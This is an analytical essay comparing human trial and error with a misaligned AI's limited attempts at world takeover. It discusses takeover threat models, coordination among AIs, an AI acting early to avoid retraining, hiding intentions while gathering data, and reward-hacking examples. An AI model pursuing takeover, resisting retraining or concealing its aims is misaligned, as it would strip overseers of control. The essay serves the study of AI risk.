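# Human Trial and Error Compared with an AI's Few Attempts at Takeover

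## Human trial and error and an AI's attempts: the comparison

Humans gained control of the planet with crude world models, which are pictures of how the world works that are incomplete or wrong in places but still guide action. Farmers bred crops without knowing about genes, and smiths made good steel without knowing about its crystal structure. Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) infer from this that an AI with a poor world model might also be able to take control.

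The common objection is that humans had thousands of years of practice. Most of their mistakes killed a few people or a village, and everyone else could try something different. If an AI tried to seize control and failed, its developers might switch it off. The argument therefore depends on how many attempts an AI would get, and on how much an agent can achieve with a crude model in only a few attempts.

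### The argument from human dominance

Turner (2022) makes the comparison briefly in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. He is answering people who think that computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, rules out an AI clever enough to take over. He replies that humans are "physically possible intelligences" and "have come close to taking over the world". His example is Hitler, who in 1940 looked as if he might win. Supplying an army in North America involves optimization problems for which no one knows a fast exact method, but nobody would argue that Hitler was therefore bound to fail, since armies make do with rough solutions.

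This shows that an agent can get very far without solving its problems exactly, which is hard to dispute. It shows less about how many attempts that takes. Hitler had millions of people working for him, and he still lost. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that no human alive could take over the world without the cooperation of other humans. Beyond the human example, Turner also argues that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a brain, read thousands of books in seconds and run copies of itself on thousands of machines.

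Another version of the argument compares humans with chimpanzees. Humans are somewhat smarter, and they now decide what happens to chimpanzees. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls this analogy "pretty compelling" but then questions it. Supporters of the analogy sometimes add that humans probably have close to the minimum intelligence needed to gain this kind of control, since otherwise a less intelligent ancestor would have gained it first.

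The forum essay *Limits to Learning*, which draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, rejects the comparison. It argues that an individual human is hardly more intelligent than a chimpanzee, and that humans' advantage comes from cultural evolution, the slow build-up of behaviour that people copy from one another. Human brains, it says, could have done far more 10,000 years ago if the knowledge had existed. This is overstated, because the essay also credits humans with an inborn drive to imitate that chimpanzees mostly lack, which is a difference between individual brains. But the essay is still right that humans had their brains long before they controlled the planet, and that a very large number of trials came in between. It argues that an AI would also need many trials, and would have to gather its data on takeover "by trying and conspicuously failing".

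### Misalignment, takeover and decisive strategic advantage

The worry is about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Small misalignments are common. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests.

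Thorstad, who is sceptical about takeover, points out that misalignment of this size need not threaten anyone. For example, an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned. To want control over humanity whatever the consequences, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing power, or value something else enough to outweigh their loss. He argues that the leading arguments do not show that developers will build such systems.

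The experimental evidence is inconclusive. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence rather than a probability. The systems they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier. They also warned that responsible researchers may never be able to run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties. The question about attempts is a later one, which is whether an AI that did want control could get it.

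Takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against its will and in a way humans cannot reverse. An agent or group has a decisive strategic advantage if it would succeed at takeover if it tried. Carlsmith distinguishes four types:

- Unilateral: one AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent.
- Coordination: a set of AI agents could take over by acting together, and they are able to coordinate.
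- Short-term correlation: if a set of AI agents all sought power in harmful ways within a fairly short period, humans would lose control, even with no coordination among the agents.
- Long-term correlation: the same thing would happen if the agents' power-seeking were spread over a fairly long period.

Carlsmith thinks people can prevent the unilateral type by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any single system. The coordination type is harder to prevent, because the AIs that hold one dangerous AI in check could themselves form the coalition. Cutting communication between them would help but would not stop short-term correlation. A war, a disaster, or the sight of one AI attempting a takeover could tempt many systems at once. Long-term correlation is easier to deal with, because if two incidents are six months apart, people can contain the first before the second begins.

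The number of attempts depends on the type of takeover. A unilateral takeover needs one agent to try once. In the correlated cases, no agent has to attempt a takeover, because many separate grabs for power can add up to a takeover even if most of them fail.

Carlsmith calls the first moment at which AIs hold such an advantage humanity's "first critical try". From then on, people depend on the AIs' motives and get no second chance if those motives are bad. The AIs may get more than one try. Twenty of their attempts could fail before that moment and the next succeed after it, and humanity would still have had only one critical try.

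By definition, an AI with a decisive strategic advantage succeeds if it tries. But the definition leaves open how an AI with a crude model would reach that position, or how it would know that it had.

### Four parts of an iteration budget

An iteration budget is the number of attempts an agent can make and learn from before time runs out or a failure prevents further attempts. That number depends on what counts as an attempt. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes attempts at a whole project from attempts at its steps. A company that makes athletic shoes can try many designs, but its founders usually get one chance at the company. The company is therefore a one-shot problem, meaning that if the whole project fails there is no second try,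 even if some of its steps can be repeated. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy of composition to infer that a project can be repeated because its steps can.

He is writing about humanity's chances with superintelligence, but the same distinction applies to an AI's chances against humanity. It also complicates the human side of the comparison, because people in prehistory were trying to catch fish and survive winters, not to dominate the planet. Their dominance resulted from those efforts. If each effort counts as an attempt at dominance, an AI's small steps should count too.

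With that settled, four quantities decide what an iteration budget is worth.

| Quantity | Humans gaining control of the planet | A misaligned AI seeking takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Very many, by many groups over thousands of years | Disputed: anything from one to thousands |
| Chance that a failure ends the series | Low for the species, often high for the people who failed | Disputed: high if people notice and respond well, lower if other copies carry on |
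| Information gained per attempt | Disputed: little if people copied what worked without knowing why | Disputed: perhaps more per observation, but only about what it can observe |
| How much of it is retained | A good deal, with losses when groups died out or forgot | Disputed: exact records, but retraining or replacement may remove the lesson or the aim |

The number of attempts depends partly on how long the AI has. The forum post *Can the AI afford to wait* gives reasons to think the time is short. Further training might change the AI's goal, which is as bad as defeat by the standards of the old goal. Its developers might also abandon the model for a better one. An AI in this position has to weigh how fast its goal is drifting against how fast its chances are improving, and it may act early, with poor odds. But it may not need many attempts. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a future kind of AI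 that goes from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, and so gains a decisive strategic advantage before anyone has deployed it. There would be no earlier real-world attempts to learn from. The essay acknowledges that this belief is unusual and that large language models have developed quite differently.

A trap is a state from which an agent cannot recover, whatever it does next. It may not look like a disaster at the time. Yudkowsky gives the example of Viking 1, a lander that had worked on Mars for six years when, in November 1982, engineers sent it a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates and nobody could undo the mistake. For an AI, the comparable failure is one that leaves it unable to try again with the same aims. Humans mostly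 fell into traps one group at a time. *Limits to Learning* mentions Arctic explorers who starved because they lacked what the Inuit knew, but their deaths did not stop anyone else from learning it.

An AI's intelligence ought to help most by letting it learn more from each attempt. Its sample efficiency, meaning how much it learns from a given number of observations or attempts, might be much higher than a person's. But no amount of thinking lets a learner extract information that its data doesn't contain. In *The bullseye framework*, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal considers the suggestion that a superintelligence could work out general relativity from a few webcam frames of a falling apple. He thinks it could not, because the footage does not show that masses attract each other. It is an open question how much of the information needed for a takeover is already in the data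 an AI has.

*Limits to Learning* suggests that early humans built up culture and lost it several times before it lasted. An AI can store an exact record of what happened and pass it to every copy. But its developers may retrain or replace it, and a successor that inherits the lesson may not share the aim. People also keep records, so both sides learn from a failed attempt that people notice.

### The arithmetic

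Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and a failure costs nothing but the attempt, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent attempt has a success probability p of 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 50% after 69, and 95% after 300. An agent that can fail without penalty and try 300 times will therefore probably succeed, even with a model so crude that it fails 99 times in 100.

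Now suppose that each failure ends the series with probability d, and that otherwise the agent may try again for as long as it likes. Call the chance of eventual success S. The agent either succeeds at once, with probability p, or it fails and survives, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and is back where it started. So S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + d(1 − p)).

With p still at 1%, S is about 91% when d is 0.1%, 50% when d is 1%, 9% when d is 10% and 2% when d is 50%. In the last case, being allowed unlimited attempts helps very little, because the series lasts about two attempts on average.

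For small p, the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of d to p. Halving the chance that a failure is fatal helps about as much as doubling the chance of success. For even odds of eventual success, a model needs a p of only about 0.1% if one failure in a thousand is fatal, but about 33% if half of all failures are.

Nobody has measured p or d for takeover, and the 1% is only an example. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. If the 1% reflects doubt about whether a plan can work at all, and the agent repeats the same plan, then 300 attempts still give a 1% chance of success, because whatever makes the first attempt fail will make the rest fail too. Repetition helps only if the agent changes something between attempts, and a sufficiently wrong model of the world may prevent that. Titotal imagines an AI that is almost certain the Earth is flat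 and meets every contrary observation with a more elaborate conspiracy theory.

Both formulas hold p constant, but learning raises it and opponents lower it. If p starts at 1% and gains one percentage point after every failure, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 43%, against 10% with no learning. If every failure instead alerts people and halves p, an unlimited series starting at 1% has only about a 2% chance of success, even though no failure ends it. Titotal expects something like this second case, because he thinks each warning shot (a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that alerts people to the danger) would make the next attempt harder. His conclusion depends on the defences improving faster than the AIs do, and the arithmetic cannot show whether they would.

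### Where the views part

One view is that an AI must fail before it can succeed, because nobody has ever taken over the world and the missing knowledge can only come from trying. Another is that an AI can replace attempts with reasoning and what humans have already learned and written down. A third is that an AI would have many attempts, since it could run in many copies and make many small efforts that would do it little harm if they failed.

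They disagree about the following points:

- whether an attempt means a whole bid for control or each small step towards one
- how much of the knowledge that takeover requires is already in the human record, and how much an agent could get only by acting
- how well practice in simulation or on harmless tasks carries over to the real thing
- whether an AI can work in a closed loop during a single bid, observing results and adjusting as it goes, or has to commit to a plan in advance and run it open loop
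- how likely people are to notice a failure and to respond in a way that ends the series
- whether the lessons of a failure reach a later system that still has the same aims
- whether learning raises the chance of success faster than alerted opponents lower it

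## The view that an AI must fail before it can succeed

People who hold this view mostly accept that an AI could become much cleverer than a human. They think it would still be bad at anything it had never practised, and that the only way to practise taking over the world is to try it where people can see.

### The argument from data

*Limits to Learning* contains the most general version. The essay does not number its premises, but its argument runs roughly like this:

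1. How good an agent is at a task depends on its data about that task, which it gets from its own experience or by copying others.
2. Thinking harder gets more out of the data, with diminishing returns, but cannot supply data that is missing.
3. If nobody has ever done a task, there is nobody to copy, so the data can come only from attempts.
4. Nobody has ever taken over the world.
5. Most attempts at something new fail, and a failed takeover is hard to miss.
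6. An AI would therefore have to fail at takeover, conspicuously, before it could succeed.

Some of the support for this view comes from human history. Westerners used Roman numerals for over a thousand years, until a better system arrived from outside the West. They were no less intelligent than people today, so the essay concludes that even a simple idea is very hard to find by thinking. Einstein built on Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and the result of the Michelson–Morley experiment.

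The rest of the support comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how well a language model will perform from its size and the amount of text it learns from. The essay treats size as a measure of thinking and the amount of text as a measure of observing. A common form of the law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. As N grows without limit, the term A/N^a approaches zero, but B/D^b does not change. So making the model larger cannot remove the error that comes from having too little data.

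However, model size and data enter the formula in the same way. More data cannot make up for a model that is too small, and data has diminishing returns too. If b is 0.3, halving the last term takes about ten times as much text. The essay's claim that extra data soon becomes much more valuable than extra thinking is true only of a model already large for the data it has. A more serious problem is that D counts text of every kind. The law has no term for attempts at a particular task, so it cannot show that data about takeover has to come from attempts at takeover.

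Go looks like a counterexample to the argument. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself, and within days it surpassed what human players had worked out over centuries. According to the essay, self-play gave it virtually unlimited data, so the only practical limit was the size of the model. Go is a human invention with exact rules, so a computer can reproduce it perfectly, but nobody can reproduce the world that way. This reply is fair, but it weakens the conclusion. AlphaGo Zero did fail many times before it succeeded, and its failures did it no harm and alerted nobody. If an AI can fail in a simulation instead of the real world, the argument depends on how closely the simulation has to match the world, which would have to be tested by experiment.

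### Objections to the argument from data

A clever AI might collect its data quietly. *Limits to Learning* answers that the AI would have to learn to do this too, and could not do it in one shot either. This answer is weak because people hide their intentions from one another all the time and have written a great deal about how they do it. An AI could copy them, and *Limits to Learning* itself holds that most skills spread by copying.

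Another objection is that we can predict that a superior player will win without knowing which moves it will make. The essay agrees that anyone can predict that the program AlphaZero will beat a human at chess, but points out that this prediction depends on knowing that AlphaZero had plenty of chess to learn from. Similarly, it argues that an AI trying to become more capable by rewriting its own code would be working by trial and error, and that an error could be fatal to it.

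In the comments under the essay, a reader objects that some people are far better than others at copying and reusing ideas. The author replies that the mathematician John von Neumann was perhaps as good at this as anyone has been and still did not cure his own cancer. The author also allows that a few practical problems, such as predicting the motions of the planets, have turned out to have a fairly general solution. Von Neumann's failure to become unstoppable is weak evidence about AI, because he was one man with a human lifespan and software can run in many copies. The author concedes in the essay that a group of AIs could threaten humanity even if a single one could not.

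*Contra EY*, a forum post written against Yudkowsky, uses dates to argue that new things take a long time. Some engineering projects have been very quick. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 fighter in 143 days, and Moderna had a first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But those projects built on decades of earlier work. When the technology was new, progress was slower:

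- The Wright brothers needed 4 years to build a successful aircraft, and mass production took another 23.
- Submarines took 63 years to get from a working prototype to sinking a warship.
- The atomic bomb came 40 years after Einstein's paper on relativity.

The post infers that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could act in the physical world without relying on people.

These dates measure elapsed time, not the number of attempts. For much of those 63 years there was little pressure to build a better submarine, and Einstein's paper was not an attempt at a bomb. One commenter agreed that an AI would need a lot of trial and error to develop a major new technology, but doubted that it would be as slow as humans, especially if humans helped it. The dates do support the more modest claim that knowing a principle is a long way from having a working machine.

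### Motive, capability and the bullseye framework

Titotal's bullseye framework adds motive to the argument. He imagines two targets. One contains the AIs whose values are good enough that they don't want to kill or enslave everyone, and the other contains the AIs that could conquer the planet. He thinks the outcome depends on which target AI development hits first. Each AI falls into one of four groups:

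| | Could not take over | Could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Does not want to | Flawed tool, which may still do harm by accident or in the wrong hands | "Friendly superman", powerful and safe |
| Wants to | Warning shot, if it tries and people defeat it | Human extinction or enslavement |

The groups need not be equally likely, and motive may depend on capability, since a weak AI might not want to take over if it can see that it would lose. In one of titotal's illustrations, one AI in a million is friendly and one in a billion is capable of world domination, which would make nearly every AI a potential warning shot. Titotal also says an AI might act early despite poor odds because a more powerful AI with different goals could soon overtake it.

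The framework only classifies AIs and can't show how big either target is. titotal has separate arguments about that, one of which concerns bugs. All complex software has bugs and all humans and animals have mental flaws, so he assumes by default that an advanced AI will have flaws too. Its developers will find the flaws that affect its work, but they have much less reason to find the others. Bobby Fischer, for example, believed wild conspiracy theories, and this made no difference to his chess. titotal expects an AI to be especially flawed at conquering the planet, because nobody will be building one to do that.

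One of his readers objected that developers will train AIs in most of the abilities that conquest requires, because they want systems that can plan, do research, persuade people and run large organizations. Running a multinational company has much more in common with taking control of people than playing chess has with judging conspiracy theories. Another reader replied that no human specializes in all these areas, and that the best performers in each will probably still be specialized systems. That may be true, but general-purpose models have tended to improve at many things at once, as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. AIs could still have flaws, but the objection removes much of the reason to expect flaws that would protect people from a takeover.

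Titotal's other argument comes from his own field, computational physics. Physicists know the equation that describes the electrons in a crystal, but they can't solve it exactly. Even for a piece of salt with 28 electrons, on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, writing down the state of the electrons would take more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. So physicists use approximations, and the better ones take longer. These are his estimates for a supercomputer with 128 cores:

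| Electrons | Rough method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even the most accurate version he discusses gets the band gap of diamond wrong by 8%. (The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and in an LED it determines the colour of the light.)

Other problems are impossible because information is missing. Suppose an AI talks to someone for a week and then gets one guess at their password, which is the name of their first cat. If the cat came from a stranger who had already named it, almost nothing in the conversation will help the AI guess the name.

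Titotal believes that every plan for world domination contains steps an AI could not work out in advance, and he has argued this in detail against a nanotechnology scenario. The AI would have to experiment, which would make the takeover much slower. Some of the experiments would go wrong, and each would give people a chance to notice.

Titotal calls such steps "incomputable", meaning only that nobody could compute them in the time available. But a problem can be very hard in general and still be easy in a particular case. No general method can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop, but programmers can tell for many real programs by reading them. A planner can also avoid the hard cases. An engineer who can't predict how one material will behave may be able to use another. So titotal would need to show that every workable plan includes a step the AI can neither predict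 nor avoid, which he has not done.

He allows that a plan with perhaps a 0.01% chance of success might exist. By the formula for repeated independent attempts, an AI with that chance on each attempt would have only about a 9% chance of ever succeeding, even if each failure had just a 0.1% chance of stopping it for good.

### Skills that need practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) applies the argument to AIs that do AI research. Reed thinks that once AIs can do this research by themselves, they would mainly get better at passing tests. Many people instead expect that a data centre full of them will soon be better than humans at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

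Reed starts from the claim that most skills need practice. AI models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are not close to being able to practise law. Companies now improve their models partly by building environments in which a model practises a task and gets a reward for success. Mechanize, which makes these environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each one to correct a single observed failure. Reed argues that companies would not have to correct failures one at a time if skills carried over easily between tasks.

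He then argues that for most tasks the data for practice does not exist. Programming is an exception, because the internet contains an enormous amount of code. But for raising investment or negotiating with an armed group, it mostly contains descriptions and advice. Learning from those is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AIs to today's level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work.

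The usual reply is that future models will be more sample-efficient. Reed doubts that algorithms have improved much in sample efficiency, and thinks better data explains most of the progress so far. His main answer is that even a vastly more efficient learner learns nothing without data. That is true, but he has not shown that there is no relevant data. Chess commentary contains some information about how to play, and a good enough learner might get much more out of it than current models do. So sample efficiency still matters wherever people have written about a task, even if they didn't record each step.

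Reed also does not think that simulated or synthetic data will fill the gap. AIs in a data centre would have trouble telling whether they were really improving. On SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects, the projects' human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept. Some information also does not exist until people act, an idea he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, so nobody can accurately simulate their choices beforehand. Reed compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but about five minutes into the game the plan has almost nothing to do with what is happening.

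The last objection Reed considers is that an AI might leave the data centre with a method of learning good enough to pick up everything else as it went along. He answers that nobody could develop such a method without a varied set of real problems to test it on, as evolution had. This answer is less convincing, because a method of learning can work on problems that played no part in its design, although it is hard to know in advance which ones. Algebra played no part in the evolution of human brains, but people learned it with a lot of help from others.

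Reed says that the claim that companies lack the data is partly a guess, and that he may have misunderstood Hayek. He allows that simulation may work, and that companies might get the data without selling their models widely, for example by building factories and having the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. But he thinks this would also be slow and expensive. He still expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, after a great deal of practice in ordinary businesses.

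### Whether the failures have to be takeovers

These arguments make a good case that an AI would need data it does not yet have. But *Limits to Learning* draws the much stronger conclusion that the AI would need to fail at takeover before it could succeed. The essay's own example of the moon landing shows the difference. The astronauts, it notes, trained exhaustively in simulators and experimental vehicles, and the engineers had the budget to build rockets that failed. All of that was necessary, and some of the training was fatal. Yet the first crew that tried to land on the Moon succeeded, after practising the parts of the task.

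A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* complains that people keep treating humanity's first critical try as if it ruled out learning from experience. An AI could also learn a lot before its one attempt.

*Contra EY* forecasts that people will let an AI run complex experiments for decades because they expect to benefit from the results. Many of these experiments presumably fail, but nobody sees a failed takeover, because the AI does not attempt one until it is ready. Reed's prediction that AIs will learn through use in the economy similarly implies that they can learn from failures other than failed takeovers. An AI that negotiates for a company will sometimes lose a deal, but the company will probably let it negotiate again. This is low-stakes feedback, meaning information from attempts whose failure leaves the learner able to try again.

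How far this kind of practice helps depends on whether takeover is one new task or a combination of familiar ones. Suppose it consists of 20 steps that all have to succeed, and the AI has practised each one separately until it succeeds with probability r. If the steps are independent, the chance that the takeover succeeds is r^20, which is 12% if r is 90%, 82% if r is 99%, and 98% if r is 99.9%. So an agent can be very likely to succeed at something it has never tried if it is extremely reliable at each part. But a single step that it cannot practise can make the attempt a bad bet. If it has a 99% chance at each of 19 steps and only a 10% chance at the other one, its overall chance is about 8%.

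People have already done many of the things a takeover would involve, such as overthrowing governments, conquering neighbours and building monopolies, and they have left detailed records of how they did it. An AI would therefore start with some information about takeover. But nobody has done these things on a global scale, and the steps would affect one another, so assuming that they are independent favours the AI.

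The hardest part of a takeover to practise would probably be handling people's response once they realize what is happening. Hayek's point applies better here than to most business tasks. People have not decided what they would do about an AI openly trying to take control, so the AI can't look up the answer, and a simulation would have to guess it. Ordinary work would not provide the answer either, because negotiating contracts doesn't show an AI how governments react to an attempted takeover.

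Practice shows an agent how good it is as well as making it better, so an AI that has not tried would also have trouble estimating its chances. Reed gives the example of an AI that has only a test score to judge whether it has made its successor better at becoming president of the United States. Without practice, a cautious AI might never think its odds were good enough to act. An overconfident one might act too soon and fail in public, much as the argument predicts.

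This is a reason to expect some AIs to fail, but it doesn't mean that every AI has to. An AI could learn from the way people have responded to wars, epidemics and sabotage, and from other AIs that had tried and failed. If copying matters as much as *Limits to Learning* claims, the AI that eventually succeeded might never have failed at takeover itself.

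## The view that reasoning and inherited knowledge replace attempts

Many people who worry about takeover accept that an AI would have little chance to practise it. They think a good enough reasoner could succeed anyway. Their view rests on three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- A better reasoner learns more from each observation.
- An AI inherits much of what people learned from their own trials, because people wrote it down.
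- A capable planner can choose plans that need little testing.

### Learning more from each observation

The best-known case for the claim about observations is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have collected about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte, and they work out that the bits form a picture of a world with five dimensions. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and people gradually infer the physics of that world. The senders are slow and not very bright, and humans eventually outwit them.

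Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He adds that it might even guess general relativity from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

A summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a post that reopened the story for discussion, makes a weaker claim. It says that a huge team of physicists and cryptographers could get something like Galileo's law, that falling objects accelerate at a constant rate, from one or two frames. Taken literally, even this asks too much. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the apple's heights in successive frames, a time t apart, its acceleration is

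(x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / t²

The calculation therefore needs three frames, unless motion blur shows the speed. Any three heights fit some constant acceleration, so checking whether the acceleration is constant takes at least four frames.

Titotal replied that the frames do not contain the information needed for either theory of gravity, because they do not show masses attracting each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. In ten seconds the attraction would move each apple about a nanometre, which a webcam could not detect. (Titotal's figure is about a tenth of this, apparently because he forgot to divide the force by the apple's mass.) To measure such a small attraction, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure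 to keep out the wind.

An AI that had seen only the apple could also explain its fall in simpler ways. The ground might pull equally on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Evidence that favours general relativity over Newton's theory is even harder to find. Mercury's orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and the Sun bends passing starlight by about one two-thousandth of a degree. At the end, Titotal reveals that his own pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither theory.

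Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds between two theories, explains why more intelligence would not help. Let G be general relativity and N Newton's theory. Then

P(G | frames) / P(N | frames) = [P(G) / P(N)] × [P(frames | G) / P(frames | N)]

The last ratio compares how strongly each theory predicts the frames. Both theories predict almost exactly the same fall for an apple, so the ratio is almost 1 and a perfect reasoner ends with nearly the odds it started with. A thousand more apples would hardly change the odds, but a few good photographs of stars near the Sun during an eclipse could change them a lot. Using data well means thinking of G and calculating the ratio correctly, but the reasoner also needs the right data, which are observations for which the ratio is far from 1.

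Yudkowsky accepts this in principle. He writes in his story that one bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, so 20 bits could at best pick out one possibility from about a million. He adds that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he argues that people are nowhere near these limits. He and titotal are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky says that the AI would think of general relativity, while titotal takes him to mean that it would have good grounds to believe the theory. Thinking of a theory early would help the AI know what to look for, but a plan that depends on the theory will fail if the theory is wrong.

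The events of the story fit titotal's point quite well. After years of work on the first picture, the scientists still have two rival theories, and they need the second picture to decide between them. After the third, they have to make a major revision. Later, people learn a great deal by reading the aliens' physics papers.

The scientists have a good way to test theories without new data. They show gifted students only the first 32 rows of a picture, then check the students' theories against the other 224. An AI could do the same with any records it has and find many mistakes in its world model without acting on the world, but it would not find mistakes about things the records leave out.

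*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, adds that people and machines often cannot work out everything their data imply. A map of several hundred cities determines the shortest route through all of them, but checking every route would take longer than the age of the universe. However, cleverer methods have found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of points.

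The essay mainly argues that a superintelligence could not start out knowing nothing. It holds that intelligence consists mostly of stored, reusable patterns, which take a lot of data and time to acquire, so training an AI must be slow. This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could work everything out from a webcam. It is much weaker against an AI that has finished training, because the slow learning is over before the AI attempts anything.

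### What an AI would inherit

A real AI could look up general relativity, so it would not need to derive it from an apple. The written record contains the results of an enormous number of trials, most of which would be expensive or dangerous to repeat. For example, engineers look up the strength of a grade of steel in a table instead of calculating it from the laws of physics. The table exists because someone clamped a sample in a machine and pulled until it broke.

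The record also contains histories and accounts of failures. An AI can learn much of what an air crash taught by reading the report on it. Failures are harder to find than successes because people have less reason to publish them, and people who fail at something illegal have good reason to hide it. The AI can also learn from material that doesn't exactly match its task. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* mentions that GPT-2, an early language model that had learned from text, could identify images reasonably well with few changes.

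Some things are missing from the record:

- **Tacit skill.** A surgeon can describe how to tie a knot inside a patient, but a student who has read the description still has to practise.
- **Present local facts.** No book says what a particular official believes this week, or whether a particular machine is working.
- **Any case of AI takeover.** There is plenty of fiction and speculation about it, but these show what people imagine would happen.

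An AI could pick up skills and local facts without attempting a takeover, by doing ordinary work and by asking or looking.

People who think an AI could do without attempts also argue that it need not repeat the human path, whichever account of human success is right. If humans succeeded mainly because each of them could reason better than other animals, an AI that reasoned better than humans would have the same kind of advantage from the start. If they succeeded through cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that each generation copies and adds to, the AI begins with that culture already in place. Humans accumulated it slowly because they die, forget, sleep and can each learn only a small part of it. Software can run as long as it has power, and one system can read more than any person could in a lifetime.

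This is a strong argument about speed, since humans took thousands of years to produce knowledge that can be copied quickly and easily. It is a weaker argument about who would win. Chimpanzees had almost no cumulative culture when humans began to outcompete them, but an AI's opponents would have the same libraries it had, along with their tacit skills and local knowledge. If culture matters most, an AI only slightly better at using it might become one more valuable contributor to the human economy. To gain control through inherited knowledge, an AI would have to use it far better than all the people and other AIs with access to it.

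### Plans that need little testing

In *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (2023), johnswentworth and Lorell describe an exercise that johnswentworth has run several times. He rolls a metal ball down a toy-car ramp and off a table, and participants must say beforehand where to put a cup on the floor to catch it. They can measure anything they like and run parts of the course, but they get only one complete run.

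Finding where the ball lands is easy for anyone who knows its speed as it leaves the ramp. If it leaves horizontally at speed v, from a height h above the floor, it travels a distance

d = v√(2h/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The difficulty is finding v. The post follows two characters based on real participants, and the one called Alison calculates v from the height of the ramp. A ball that slides down a rigid ramp of height H without friction leaves at √(2gH). A solid ball that rolls without slipping leaves at √(10gH/7), about 15% slower, because some of the energy goes into making it spin. Alison remembers to correct for this. She also sees that the ramp bends, but decides that the bending can't matter much. Her ball misses the cup completely.

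The character Robert first films a falling ball and checks, frame by frame, that it moves as the textbook predicts. He then films the ball rolling down the ramp and has someone stop it at the bottom. He uses the distance it moves between frames to work out its speed at the end of the ramp. He repeats this to see whether the speed is consistent, moves the cup half an inch further out on a hunch, and succeeds.

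Robert never learns why Alison's calculation failed, and *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* leaves open whether the bending was the main cause. He doesn't need to know, because the ramp affects where the ball lands only through the ball's exit speed and direction. A crude model is therefore enough once he has found the right thing to measure. He still has to measure the speed precisely, because the landing distance is proportional to it. If the ball should land 80 centimetres away, a 10% error in the speed moves the landing point by 8 centimetres, which is enough to miss most cups.

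In the comments, johnswentworth puts the success rate at about 5–15% and says that roughly half of the successes are lucky. One participant got the right answer by accidentally losing a factor of two in a calculation. About half of those who measured the speed on video succeeded, but he remembers only about four such cases, and two successes in four are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 7% and 93%. One group averaged its measured speed with a calculated one, as a compromise between two members. The exercise shows that people can get something right on the first try without relying on luck, but that most don't find the method for doing so.

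Several readers thought Robert had come too close to a full rehearsal, since the rules discouraged trials covering more than about half the course. Johnswentworth answered that the rules explicitly allowed people to roll the ball down the ramp and stop it at the bottom. Another commenter, Jim Pivarski, said he could tell which effects were small only because he had solved similar problems before, so for him "It wasn't the first try." As with the Moon landing, only the complete run was new.

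A planner can also choose a design that depends less on what the planner doesn't know. A reply to the forum post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who explains that aircraft wings rarely break because engineers make them much stronger than their calculations require. Similarly, water still comes out of a tap even though nobody can predict the swirls of turbulence in the pipe.

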